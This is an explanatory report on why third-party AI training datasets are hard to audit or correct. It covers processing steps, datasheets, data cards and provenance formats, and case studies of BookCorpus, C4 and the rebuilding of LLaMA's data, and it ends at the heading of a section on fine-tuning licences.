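# Why training datasets made by others are hard to audit or correct, and what provenance documentation restores

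## What it takes to audit or correct a dataset made by someone else

Developers train AI models on very large collections of text, images and other data, and few gather all of it themselves. Crawling the web at scale takes money and specialist staff, so many start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has been running since 2007, or from a dataset that another group has filtered from it. A *third-party dataset* is one that a developer trains on but did not collect or filter.

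Reusing someone else's dataset saves a lot of duplicated effort. Later, however, a newspaper may ask whether its articles are in the dataset, or a researcher may find in it the exam questions that developers use to test finished models. The people who receive these complaints often had no part in choosing the contents, and they can answer only from the records that came with the files.

*Auditing* a dataset means checking its contents, sources and processing against a stated question or claim, such as the claim that no page in it comes from a hospital. *Correcting* it means removing, replacing or relabeling items and issuing a version that others can use. Both get harder with every processing step between the original item and the trained model, because most of those steps discard information.

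### From web page to model

When a crawler requests a recipe page from a small cooking site, with the quantities in a table, it saves what the server returns. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the two formats in which Common Crawl publishes the result: WARC files hold the full HTML and the details of the request, while WET files hold only text. Anyone who starts from the WET file has lost the markup, including the table's structure and any licence notice the site's owner put there.

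Many dataset makers therefore go back to the WARC file and run an extractor, a program that pulls the main text out of the HTML and drops menus and other clutter. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) applied the same later filters to the output of three popular extractors. Of the pages that passed the filters, 61% passed with only one of the three extractors. Models trained on the different versions scored about the same on standard language benchmarks, so a developer would have had little reason to notice the difference. One of the extractors, jusText, generally removes tables, which would leave the recipe without its quantities. If the makers did not record which extractor and settings they used, an outsider who repeats every other step correctly still gets a substantially different set of pages.

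An auditor next needs to know the *filtering steps*, the rules and classifiers that decide which collected items stay. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually full figures for these steps. The pipeline started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed addresses on a blocklist, documents that were too short or too long, documents full of symbols or repetition, common spam phrases, and text that a classifier did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion documents. An auditor who has only these cannot tell which rule rejected a missing page, or whether some rule disproportionately removed text by one kind of writer. RedPajama v2, another web dataset, avoids this problem because it was released unfiltered, with each filter's result attached as a label, so users can apply the filters or ignore them. This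 makes the download much larger.

Unlike filtering, deduplication discards pages that nobody objected to. The Olmo team first removed exact copies by comparing *hashes*. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file or a text. Identical inputs give identical hashes, and changing a single character gives a different one, so two people can compare files without opening either. Removing exact copies cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents, removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion, and removing long passages that recurred across the collection left 9.7 billion.

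Removing near-copies is harder to reproduce than removing exact ones. In FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues broke each document into five-word sequences and computed 112 fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints agree in any one group. If *s* is the share of sequences they have in common, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 77% for documents that are 75% similar. Someone repeating the step with different hash functions will get somewhat different matches. Matches also chain together, so two documents can end up in the same cluster because both resemble a third.

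Suppose nine other sites have copied the recipe. Deduplication keeps only one of the ten versions. FineWeb's makers kept a random member of each cluster of duplicates, and Olmo's kept the most recently crawled. In both cases the surviving text may carry a copier's address, so the cook may find nothing when she searches for her own site. Some makers now keep the duplicates. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese web text, lets users keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster's number and size.

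The order of work matters too. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots, starting with the newest, which removed as much as 90% of the oldest ones. When they checked a 2013 snapshot, the text they had kept was worse than the text they had removed, so they switched to deduplicating each snapshot separately. Someone rebuilding the dataset would need to know how the deduplication was done, as well as every threshold.

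Developers then choose how much of each kind of data to include in the training mix. The Olmo team sorted its web text into 480 buckets, by 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and sampled from them to make a mix of about 6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It repeated the best material up to seven times and dropped the worst. Unless someone records what was sampled, nobody can later tell whether the model was trained on a given document seven times or never. Even in this very open project, a footnote in *Olmo 3* describes the released mixes as "reconstructions" of what the training runs sampled. They account for all the tokens, but they list a document even if it contributed only one.

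After a dataset's release, other people download it and filter, translate or merge it to make new datasets, called *derivatives*. Some derivatives have their own derivatives. For example, the LaTeX scientific papers in Olmo's training data came from Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from RedPajama. The original publisher has no list of these derivatives unless each maker reports back.

Training is the last step and the most opaque. It adjusts the model's numerical weights in response to the text, and the weights contain no index of documents. *Membership tests* are methods for deciding whether a given item was in a dataset or in a model's training data. They are unreliable when only the model is available, because a model can memorise a passage and still not produce it on request.

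### Four tasks

Someone with a complaint about a dataset may need to **find** the affected items, **trace** their sources, **rebuild** the dataset without them, and **reach** the copies and models that already exist. These four steps are this report's own framework and don't come from a standard or statute. An audit may need only the first two, but a correction needs all four if it is to help anyone other than the dataset's maintainers.

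An invented example shows how much the records matter. A dataset of 10 million web documents includes 4,000 from the website of a clinic that published its patients' letters by mistake. In 250 cases, deduplication kept a copy from a mirror site instead of the original, so only 3,750 were crawled from the clinic's own address.

With no record at all, the developer can only search the 10 million pieces of text. A search for the clinic's name returns 3,500 documents. Reading them at a minute each takes about 58 hours and shows that 2,600 are from the clinic and 900 are news stories and directory entries. The other 1,400 clinic documents never mention the name, so the developer has no way of knowing they exist. The developer can delete the 2,600, but cannot trace the data or rerun a pipeline that nobody described, and does not know who else has a copy.

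The next case adds a *datasheet*, a document in which the makers answer set questions about the dataset as a whole. This one gives the Common Crawl snapshot, the extractor and its version, the filters, and an address for the maintainers. The developer can look up the clinic's site in the snapshot, extract the text of its pages in the same way, and search the dataset for each page. This finds the 3,750 after some days of programming, but it works only while the snapshot remains online and only if the makers named the right version of the extractor. The maintainers can also post a warning, though it will reach only the people who read it.

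If every document has a source address and a hash, the same search takes one query and a few minutes. The maintainers can then publish the 3,750 hashes, and anyone with a copy can remove the matching documents without reading a patient's letter. But if someone changed the spacing when making a derivative dataset, its hashes will not match, and the addresses will help only if the derivative kept them. The search will also miss the 250 mirrored documents unless someone recorded which documents are duplicates of each other.

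Deleting records from a dataset can lose material that rebuilding it would keep. Suppose a developer needs to remove letters that came from a clinic's website. The site also carried 60 public health leaflets, and deduplication kept the clinic's copies and discarded the health ministry's. Deleting everything from the clinic would lose the leaflets, but rerunning the pipeline on the raw pages without the clinic's would restore the ministry's copies. A good log lets the developer identify which models trained on the affected version, but neither the log nor a list of hashes can remove the letters from those models' weights.

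These records take little storage space for text. An 80-character address and a 32-byte hash take up 112 bytes per document, or about 1.1 gigabytes for the whole invented dataset. The same two fields would add about 3% to the 36.5 terabytes filled by the 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents behind Olmo 3.

### Datasheets and data cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. It groups its questions into seven parts that follow the life of a dataset. The right-hand column below matches them to the four tasks.

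| Part | Sample question | Task it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, and on whose behalf? | Trace |
| Composition | Does it rely on outside resources that may change or disappear? | Rebuild |
| Collection process | How and over what period did the creators collect the data? | Trace |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did they save the raw data, and is the software available? | Rebuild |
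| Uses | Is there a list of papers or systems that use the dataset? | Reach |
| Distribution | Will outsiders receive it, and under what licence? | Reach |
| Maintenance | Is there an erratum, and how will users hear of updates? | Reach |

Finding is missing from that column. The composition part asks whether the dataset contains confidential or offensive material, but a reader told "yes" must still search the whole dataset for it. Gebru and colleagues said they did not intend datasheets for provenance or version tracking, or as proof of what a dataset contains. They also opposed automating datasheets, because they wanted the questions to make creators think, ideally before collecting anything. They did hope that a datasheet would let others reconstruct a dataset they could not obtain. That seems reasonable for a small labelled collection, but the extractor results suggest that a prose description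 of a web-scale dataset would have to be very exact.

A *data card* is shorter. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, define it as a structured set of summaries of the facts people need about a dataset over its life, including explanations that nobody could infer from the data. They developed the format at Google over 24 months, working with 12 teams on 22 cards. The resulting template has 31 themes, including upstream sources, filtering criteria, retention policy and differences between versions. Its questions have three levels of detail: whether the dataset contains sensitive human attributes ("telescope"), whether the makers collected each one on purpose ("periscope"), and why they included it and how that might affect use ("microscope"). Staff found microscope questions hardest to answer because they had to write down things that people on the team simply knew.

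Pushkarna and colleagues also watched how people filled the cards in and found reasons to be cautious about relying on them. Teams preferred to start from a finished card for a similar dataset instead of the blank template. The copied answers were sometimes wrong for the new dataset, and errors in the first card spread to later ones. Authors who were unsure wrote "N/A", which a reader can easily take to mean the question did not apply. The best-known descendants of the idea are the dataset cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. These cards vary widely in how completely they are filled in.

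### Machine-readable records

Datasheets and data cards are written in prose, which programs cannot do much with. In 2013, W3C, the web's standards body, published a general model for recording provenance in a form programs can use. Its *PROV-Overview* (2013) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which others can use to judge its quality or reliability. Provenance is narrower than metadata. For example, an image's size is metadata but not provenance, because it is not information about how the image was made.

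In PROV, an *entity* is a thing such as a file, an *activity* is a process that uses some entities and generates others, and an *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for the activity. In an example from W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger named Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The chart's *provenance record* links it to the activity that drew it, then to a table of figures by region, then to the activity that compiled the table from a government dataset and a list of regions. It also names the employee who did both jobs. Betty can check each link in turn to find where the mistake was made. A provenance record for a training dataset has the same structure, with activities such as filtering and deduplication in place of compiling and drawing.

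*Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common metadata format for machine learning datasets that lets software load them without custom code. Version 1.1, which the industry consortium MLCommons published in January 2026, adopts the PROV provenance standard. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) lets a publisher attach provenance to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value, for instance to record which annotator chose the label on one image. The format also has fields for a version number and a hash of each file.

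According to MLCommons (2026), 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata, and Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML build it into their sites. But a valid Croissant description can contain very little. The specification requires fields such as a name, a licence and a creator, but only recommends provenance. File hashes are optional, though MLCommons strongly advises them for versioned datasets. A site can also generate the metadata from an existing data card, so anything missing from the card will be missing from the metadata. A file hash can show that a file has changed but not which document in it changed, and one file may hold millions of documents.

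So whether a record covers the whole dataset or each item matters more than its format. A record for the whole dataset describes the process that all items went through. A record for each item tells where that item came from, and without one the developer in the clinic example had to go back to the crawl. Vonderhaar, Procko and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD*, criticise data cards for covering only the dataset as a whole, and propose writing each image's history into the image file so that it isn't mislaid. They demonstrate this on one generated picture of two dogs, with the details entered by hand, and expect that storing and reading such records for hundreds of thousands of images would be difficult. Many image programs also strip embedded records when they resize or re-save a picture. A separate table of addresses and hashes survives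 resizing, although its hashes no longer match the resized files. Keeping both the embedded records and the table seems safer.

### Who gets to look

Good records help only people who are allowed to see them or the data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, sort disclosure into levels and ask which is the lowest level that would serve a given purpose. Their main criticism of current disclosure laws is that the level required is often too low to achieve the laws' aims.

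The lowest level is a description of the dataset (its size, sources and processing) and its supply chain (who collected it, under what licences and with what consent, and who labelled it). This is enough for someone who wants to know whether a dataset includes personal information in general. Outsiders can hardly check the description, since questioning a model will not reveal whether anybody gave consent.

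The next option is a membership query, in which an outsider submits a document and is told whether the dataset contains it. Shen and colleagues consider this the minimum for a person who wants to know whether a model's developer used their name and likeness, or for an author asking about a book. The answer can be hard to interpret for a short or common passage, which may occur in many places. Because the asker must already have the document, queries can check only one suspected document at a time and cannot reveal a problem that nobody suspected.

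Subset access means seeing part of the data. With a large enough random sample, an auditor can judge how well the dataset represents some population, but sampling is a poor way to find rare items. In the clinic example, a random sample of 10,000 documents would contain about four from the clinic. Full access means seeing the entire dataset, and only full access allows an exhaustive search.

Full access to a dataset does not replace records of how it was made. A developer who downloads a third-party dataset has all of it, as did the developer with 10 million texts and no source addresses. But licences, consent and payment to workers are facts about dealings between people, and a developer cannot recover them by reading the files.

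### Obstacles

Missing records are the most obvious obstacle, and many are missing because documentation takes time from people whose employers usually reward them for other work. Gebru and colleagues conceded that creators would probably write datasheets only if doing so fitted into their existing work. Auditing is also laborious, as the 58 hours of reading suggest.

Rebuilding a dataset and retraining models on it require the most computing. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 small models, using about 80,000 hours on H100 graphics chips, to choose FineWeb's processing steps. Rerunning the finished recipe doesn't require repeating those experiments, but the crawl has to be extracted and deduplicated again. Retraining a model takes far more computing. Building the base model used over 90% of the computing in the Olmo 3 project, and a developer who retrains to remove a few thousand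 documents has to repeat most of that work.

Some developers have the records but keep them private. Penedo and colleagues observe that companies often guard their curation methods as trade secrets, even when they publish the models. Legal risk also discourages disclosure. A datasheet can expose its authors' employer to claims, and when Gebru and colleagues tested their questions on product teams, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical ones when these were grouped in a separate section. Shen and colleagues add that a developer may rationally prefer a small penalty for not disclosing to a copyright suit that disclosure invites. The law can also prevent an auditor from inspecting a dataset. Child sexual abuse material is generally illegal to possess or view, even for research, so anyone who suspects it in a dataset has to work from hashes or refer the matter to an organisation with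 legal permission.

The remaining obstacle is that removing a file from a website doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. If RedPajama's maintainers withdrew a scientific paper today, the makers of Proof-Pile-2 would have to notice and issue a new version, and the Olmo team would then have to notice the new version.

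## Reconstructing missing records: BookCorpus, C4 and the LLaMA training data

When a dataset's makers leave few records, other people, usually outsiders, sometimes try to document it after its release. This is called *retrospective documentation*. Three early attempts, from 2021 to 2024, began with different materials. For BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels, two researchers had the files but hardly any description. For C4, a filtered web corpus, a team had the makers' scripts and the raw crawl. For the data behind Meta's first LLaMA models, another team had a description but not the finished dataset.

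### BookCorpus: files without a description

Zhu, Kiros and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and MIT, made BookCorpus around 2014 to train a system that matched sentences from novels with scenes in films. They scraped free books of more than 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books, and described the result in one short paragraph and six statistics. Other developers used it to train more than 30 language models, including Google's BERT. By 2021 the makers had stopped distributing it and were telling visitors to their web page to collect their own version from Smashwords.

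In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) answered as many of the questions in Gebru and colleagues' datasheet template as they could for BookCorpus. They got the files from the makers' own server through a security hole, which they reported. The files came in two forms, one with a text file for each book and one with all the sentences run together. The second form matched the published totals of 984,846,357 words and 74,004,228 sentences exactly, so they had good reason to think it was the original or something very close to it. The separate books came to only 811.6 million words. Ninety-eight of those files were empty and 655 fell short of the 20,000-word minimum, but Bandy and Vincent could not account for the whole gap.

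The researchers counted duplicates by looking for repeated file names, then comparing the files line by line with a program, and finally inspecting by hand the five books whose copies differed. Only 7,185 of the 11,038 books in BookCorpus were unique, so the total that other papers often repeated was more than 50% too high. Of the unique books, 2,930 occurred more than once and six occurred five times. Two files in one folder cannot share a name, so the copies must have been in different genre folders. This suggests that the scraper saved a book again for every genre under which Smashwords listed it.

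Many of the books carried notices that forbade copying. A sentence reserving the copyright and forbidding redistribution for any purpose occurs 111 times. A request that readers who have not bought the book return to Smashwords and buy it occurs 788 times. These counts do not give the number of restricted books, because the corpus is full of duplicates. Bandy and Vincent concluded that distributing BookCorpus had violated the restrictions on many of the books, and left the exact nature of the violations to copyright experts.

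They also found that romance was overrepresented in BookCorpus, making up 26.1% of it compared with 16.0% of the 411,826 books they found on Smashwords in April 2021. The direction of this skew seems right, but its size is less certain. Only the BookCorpus percentage counts duplicate copies. The catalogue was also about seven years newer, and its genres had apparently changed, since BookCorpus has 600 books in a "Vampires" folder and the 2021 catalogue has none. The site also hides erotica by default, which probably explains why they found fewer than the 565,000-plus books Smashwords reported.

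Bandy and Vincent could not answer some questions from the files. They wrote "unknown" for who collected the data, how they were paid, when they did it, and whether anyone had saved the raw text. They could see that somebody had cleaned the books, because most contractions had become two words, but could not work out the procedure. They answered "likely no" on whether there had been an ethics review, because the makers' paper did not mention one. They gave the same answer on whether the novelists had been notified, citing a 2016 article in *The Guardian* which reported that the researchers had not asked them. They also could not establish whether their files were the version that BERT's developers had used, which matters to a novelist who wants to know whether a particular model was trained on her book.

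Retrospective datasheets can contain errors too. Bandy and Vincent estimated that about 3,490 authors had contributed to BookCorpus by multiplying the number of unique books by the ratio of authors to free books on Smashwords. Their formula uses 7,815 books instead of the correct 7,185. Readers can correct the estimate to about 3,210 only because Bandy and Vincent published the calculation.

### C4: what the blocklist removed

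Bandy and Vincent also searched BookCorpus for words from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" terms, and found 537,878 different sentences that contained at least one. Some of these sentences had nothing worse than mild swearing. Raffel and colleagues at Google had earlier used the same list to delete web pages.

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered version of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The filtering software deleted lines that had fewer than three words or did not end in a full stop or similar mark. It dropped pages with fewer than five sentences or with placeholder text, and pages that a language detector did not rate at least 99% likely to be English. It also discarded any page that contained even one word from a blocklist, regardless of the page's length or how the word was used. The list includes slurs but also "sex", so the software would remove a hospital's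 page on sex differences in heart disease. The list's compilers had meant it for a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where blocking a harmless word does very little harm.

Google published the scripts for making C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). The researchers put three versions of C4 online for anyone to download.

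| Version | Filters | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | English only | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Without the blocklist | All except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4 | All | 365 million | 156 billion |

The second and third versions differ only in the blocklist filter, so any difference between them comes from the blocklist. It removed 30 million documents containing 42 billion tokens, an average of 1,400 tokens per document, while the documents that stayed average about 430. Long documents have more chances to contain a listed word, which is a weakness of any rule that removes a document for a single match.

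Dodge and colleagues then sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Words for sexual orientations were more likely to occur in removed documents than words for racial or ethnic groups. The team read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the pages in this small sample were of the kind the rule was meant to remove, but a sizeable minority were on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

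To see whose writing the blocklist removed, the researchers used a classifier that estimates which variety of English a text is in. Its developers had trained it on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

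Nobody could have calculated these rates from C4 alone, because the finished corpus doesn't show how many documents a filter removed or how many there were before. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison and counted 280,604 African American English documents in C4, less than 0.1% of the corpus. That count alone doesn't show whether the web has few such pages or the filters removed many. The version without the blocklist has 447,032, so the blocklist removed about 37%, which is close to the earlier result.

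The same study gives a reason to treat both percentages with caution. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to read texts that the classifier had put in that category. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of texts to which the classifier had assigned a probability of 50 to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it had assigned at least 90%. Many of the texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% therefore describes text that a classifier labelled as African American English, much of which is not in the dialect. The direction of the finding is better supported, because a separate tool that detects grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", found every feature less often after the blocklist than before it.

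Even the uncleaned version of C4 contains only pages that the language detector accepted as English, so an auditor who suspects that the detector rejects dialect would have to go back to the original crawl. The suspicion is reasonable, since Deas and colleagues found that most of the language, toxicity and quality filters they tested were more likely to keep White mainstream English.

C4 was unusually easy to examine. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on language models and datasets to see how developers removed harmful text. They found that few developers now publish their filtering scripts or the results. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention such a filter. Google's report on its Gemma models mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers", which is too vague a description for anyone to reproduce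 the filtering.

An outsider can still run published filters on fresh web pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples from an August 2024 crawl and examined sentences naming people whose gender and origin they could look up. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. One quality filter, which favours pages that resemble a reference collection, removed more of the sentences about Western men (44.6%) than about Western women (33.1%). A developer who reports only that they "filtered for quality and safety" therefore has not disclosed which groups lost more text.

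In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) applied C4's list and three other filters to the same kind of text. The list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Both rates are high partly because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Two students who read 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged content, but the team had deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. These experiments can show what a filter tends to remove, but they cannot identify the particular pages that a developer discarded from another crawl years earlier.

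### LLaMA: a description without the dataset

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that Meta had trained its models only on publicly available data. They described the seven sources in about a page and gave each one's share of the training mix. The largest were filtered Common Crawl text, at 67%, and C4, at 15%. The C4 portion lacked the text that C4's blocklist had removed. Meta released the models to researchers but not the dataset.

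Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, tried to rebuild the dataset from that page and called the result RedPajama-V1. They also published a table of the points on which they had been unsure. It covers four of the seven sources and compares the published description of each with the team's choices.

| Source | Touvron and colleagues' description | Weber and colleagues' choice |
|---|---|---|
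| Common Crawl | Five snapshots from 2017 to 2020, unnamed; a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites | One snapshot from each year from 2019 to 2023; a new classifier |
| GitHub | Filters on line length and the share of letters and digits, without values | Their own limits, such as no line over 1,000 characters |
| Wikipedia | Copies from June to August 2022 | A ready-made copy from 20 March 2023 |
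| Books | Project Gutenberg and Books3, minus books with over 90% overlap; no method given | Part of Project Gutenberg, with a standard near-duplicate method; Books3 at first, then withdrawn |

The RedPajama team had to make some of these choices because they did not have Meta's classifier, which was trained to tell pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages. Meta had discarded the pages that the classifier did not label as references. To build a replacement, the RedPajama team extracted 38 million links from Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the linked pages, trained a classifier on them, and dropped every document that scored below 0.25. Because they chose this cut-off to make their Common Crawl portion about as large as Meta's, the similar size is not evidence that the contents are similar.

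In other places the team departed from details that Meta had given. Meta's published date range ends in 2020, but three of the team's five snapshots are later, so at most two can be the ones Meta used. Their copy of Wikipedia is also at least seven months too recent. Using newer material makes sense if the goal is a good open dataset, but it makes RedPajama-V1 a less useful record of what LLaMA trained on.

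Books3 was a collection of books in an earlier open dataset, the Pile. Meta had clearly named it as a source, and the RedPajama team included it until copyright trouble made them take it down. Even a perfect description of Books3 would not have let the team keep distributing it.

To find out how close they had come, Weber and colleagues trained models on the rebuilt data using Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 3,072 graphics chips and one with 3 billion on 1,536. Summit's processors were unusual, so the team had to recompile the standard training software. Because its graphics chips were older, they also had to use a less stable number format and a lower learning rate. They did not attempt LLaMA's largest model, with 65 billion parameters, which Touvron and colleagues estimated took about 21 days to train on 2,048 newer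 chips, or roughly a million chip-hours.

On a set of 16 standard tests, the 7-billion-parameter RedPajama model scored 4.1 percentage points below LLaMA's model of the same size. It did about as well as LLaMA on tests where the model writes out an answer, and worse on those that compare the probabilities it gives to right and wrong answers. On a second set of eight tests, the averages were almost identical, although LLaMA was ahead on most of them. Weber and colleagues suspected that the number format and differences in the data both contributed to the gap. They had changed both at once, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

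Equal scores also would not have shown that the rebuilt dataset contained the same pages as the original. Li and colleagues found with their three text extractors that models trained on substantially different sets of pages can do equally well on standard tests. A benchmark can show that a rebuilt dataset is about as good for training as the original, but a person who wants to know whether LLaMA trained on her website needs the list of pages. Meta could have made that list much easier to approximate by adding one line naming the five snapshots it used.

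The LLaMA models' tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, provides some independent evidence about Meta's data. A common kind of tokenizer starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a body of text, so the order of its merges reflects what was common there. Hayase and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this order to estimate the mix of text behind several models. For LLaMA, they confirmed that the languages Meta had listed, together with code, made up nearly all of the mix (95.7%), but their estimates of each source type's share were very different from the published figures. Both sets of numbers could be right, since Meta may have built the tokenizer from a differently weighted sample, but outsiders have no way to check.

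RedPajama-V1 has since become a third-party dataset itself. Other groups cleaned and deduplicated it to make SlimPajama, and the Allen Institute used RedPajama-V1's scientific papers and Stack Exchange posts in a corpus called Dolma. Both datasets therefore inherited choices that Weber and colleagues made because Meta's description was incomplete, and the people who use them may never have heard of the original problem. Weber and colleagues documented those choices, so anyone who traces the text back to RedPajama-V1 can find them.

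### Recording what nobody knows

Bandy and Vincent marked their doubts with "likely" and "unknown", and Weber and colleagues listed theirs. Swelam, Küken and colleagues followed stricter rules in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (November 2026), an audit of the UCR archive. The archive is a standard collection of 128 datasets for testing programs that classify time series, such as heartbeats or a household's electricity use. For each dataset, they looked for the study that produced the data, the origin of the labels, and the method used to divide the data into training and test sets.

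The title refers to an experiment in which researchers made pigs bleed to see whether they could detect a haemorrhage early from measurements such as airway pressure. The archive's curators used the same recordings for a different task, identifying which of 52 pigs each one came from. Swelam and colleagues found that 52 of the 128 datasets (the matching number is a coincidence) had no real prediction problem behind their labels. In 14, the label was the person, animal or device that produced the recording. In others, the curators had used an incidental detail such as the season as the label, or the data came from a simulation or a staged demonstration.

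The auditors tagged each statement in their audit with its type of evidence. "S" means that a source document contains the statement, and the auditors quote the passage where it is decisive. "D" means that they computed it from the archive's files. "R" marks a conclusion they drew themselves, such as which of several competitions a vaguely described dataset came from. "I" marks an assumption about how people would use such a classifier in practice. If none of these answered a question, the auditors entered "unknown" or "undocumented" and noted what was missing. They counted "a fluent but unsupported account of a dataset's origin" as a defect. Under these rules, Bandy and Vincent's count of unique books would get a D and their "likely no" on ethics review an R, so a reader could see which to rely on.

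Under these rules, Swelam and colleagues marked the training/test split of ACSF1, a dataset of appliance measurements, as unclear. The two sets are the same size as those in one of the original study's test procedures, so an auditor might well conclude that the archive used that procedure. But the recordings are not the documented length, and the archive does not name a procedure.

For 65 datasets, the auditors could not tell whether the same patient, user or household occurs in both the training and test data, usually because the files do not identify the source of each recording. Another 41 definitely have this kind of overlap. In 17 of these, the auditors hashed every series and found at least one in both sets. In a dataset of crop measurements from satellite images, 2,753 of the 16,800 test series also occur in the training data. A standard classifier got 99.2% of these duplicates right,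 compared with 72.2% of the other test series.

Their handling of unknowns is not entirely consistent. They never counted "unclear" as a pass on test splits, but on labels they grouped four datasets with undocumented origins with those that had real tasks, so the true number of artificial ones may be higher than 52.

AI agents did much of the reading. One agent drafted each entry from the sources, and a second read every listed reference before looking at the draft, then checked the decisive claims against the originals. Two more agents worked out the verdicts again from the finished entries, and another reconciled their answers. People decided the cases where the agents disagreed or the reconciling agent had low confidence. This makes it practical to trace 128 datasets, some of them decades old, but an error shared by all the agents could get through without anyone looking at it. The team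 published its instructions to the agents and one record per dataset, so others can check the work.

### What can be recovered later

Contents and duplicates are the easiest to recover, because anyone with the files can count and compare them. Knowing where a collection came from tells an auditor what to look for. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a widely used set of scanned documents, traces the set's five main problems to its origin in litigation. Lawyers assembled the documents, and machine learning researchers later reused them without cleaning them up. For instance, the images contain identifying codes because legal disclosure requires them on the pages. The audit also concludes that quality checks take far less effort during a dataset's construction than afterwards, and that users generally don't do the checks the makers skipped.

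Original sources can be recovered as long as somebody keeps a copy. *ReGKG-2025* (2026) describes a project that rebuilt 19 days of missing records from GDELT, a database that extracts names, places and themes from the world's news. The team found the articles in Common Crawl and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Their 1.16-gigabyte release also includes provenance for each record and a log of decisions that people made by hand. They also ran the whole procedure on a week in June 2025 for which the original records survive, so they could compare their version with the original. The RedPajama team could download C4 in finished form, but they had none of Meta's filtered Common Crawl text to check their own version against.

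Live websites are less reliable than archived copies. Bandy and Vincent matched 2,680 of the BookCorpus novels to the 2021 Smashwords catalogue and found that 406 of them by then cost money, for a total of $1,182.21. Someone who looked only at the current pages might conclude that the collectors had taken books that were for sale.

Items that a filter discarded usually can't be recovered unless both the raw collection and the filter survive, as they did for C4. A trained model is little help in recovering them. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), Morris, Yin and colleagues describe a way to choose public documents that would change a model's weights in much the same way as its real training data did. They report that a news classifier trained on documents chosen this way was right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the real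 data. The method works even if none of the real training documents are among those it can choose from, so it is useful for building a similar model, but a chosen document may never have been in the training data. *WARP* (2026) describes how to use a fine-tuned model's weights to recover the mix of subject areas in its training data, but not the individual documents. Neither method can identify a page that a filter removed before training began.

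The reasons for a dataset's design are also hard to recover, in their case because people often never write them down. *PRITES* (2025), a framework for assessing datasets of scraped web pages, separates information about how someone made a dataset from information about why. Scripts and saved server responses can reveal part of the "how" years later. The "why" is difficult to capture automatically even while the work is going on, so somebody has to explain it in writing. If the RedPajama team had had Meta's files, they could have deduced a line-length limit from them, but not why Meta chose it.

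Consent is the clearest example of something that later work cannot supply. The BookCorpus novelists had agreed to let people read their books free of charge, and one told *The Guardian* in 2016 that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book". The dataset has no field for authors' names, so anyone asking for permission now would first have to identify some 3,200 people. Even if all of them agreed, this would not show that they had agreed in 2014.

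## Fine-tuning datasets on Hugging Face: what their documentation says and omits

Documentation can also be lost after someone has written it. This often happens with datasets for *fine-tuning*, the further training that teaches a general language model to answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. These datasets are far smaller than a web corpus, but there are thousands of them. Developers who want varied examples often download a collection that someone has compiled from other people's datasets.

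SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, is a typical component of a fine-tuning collection. It contains more than 100,000 questions that paid crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from more than 500 Wikipedia articles. Someone else can rewrite the questions as instructions and add them to a collection with several hundred other datasets, and a third person can merge that collection with another. The third person may then list one licence for the whole merged collection or leave the licence field blank.

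### Tracing licences back to the makers

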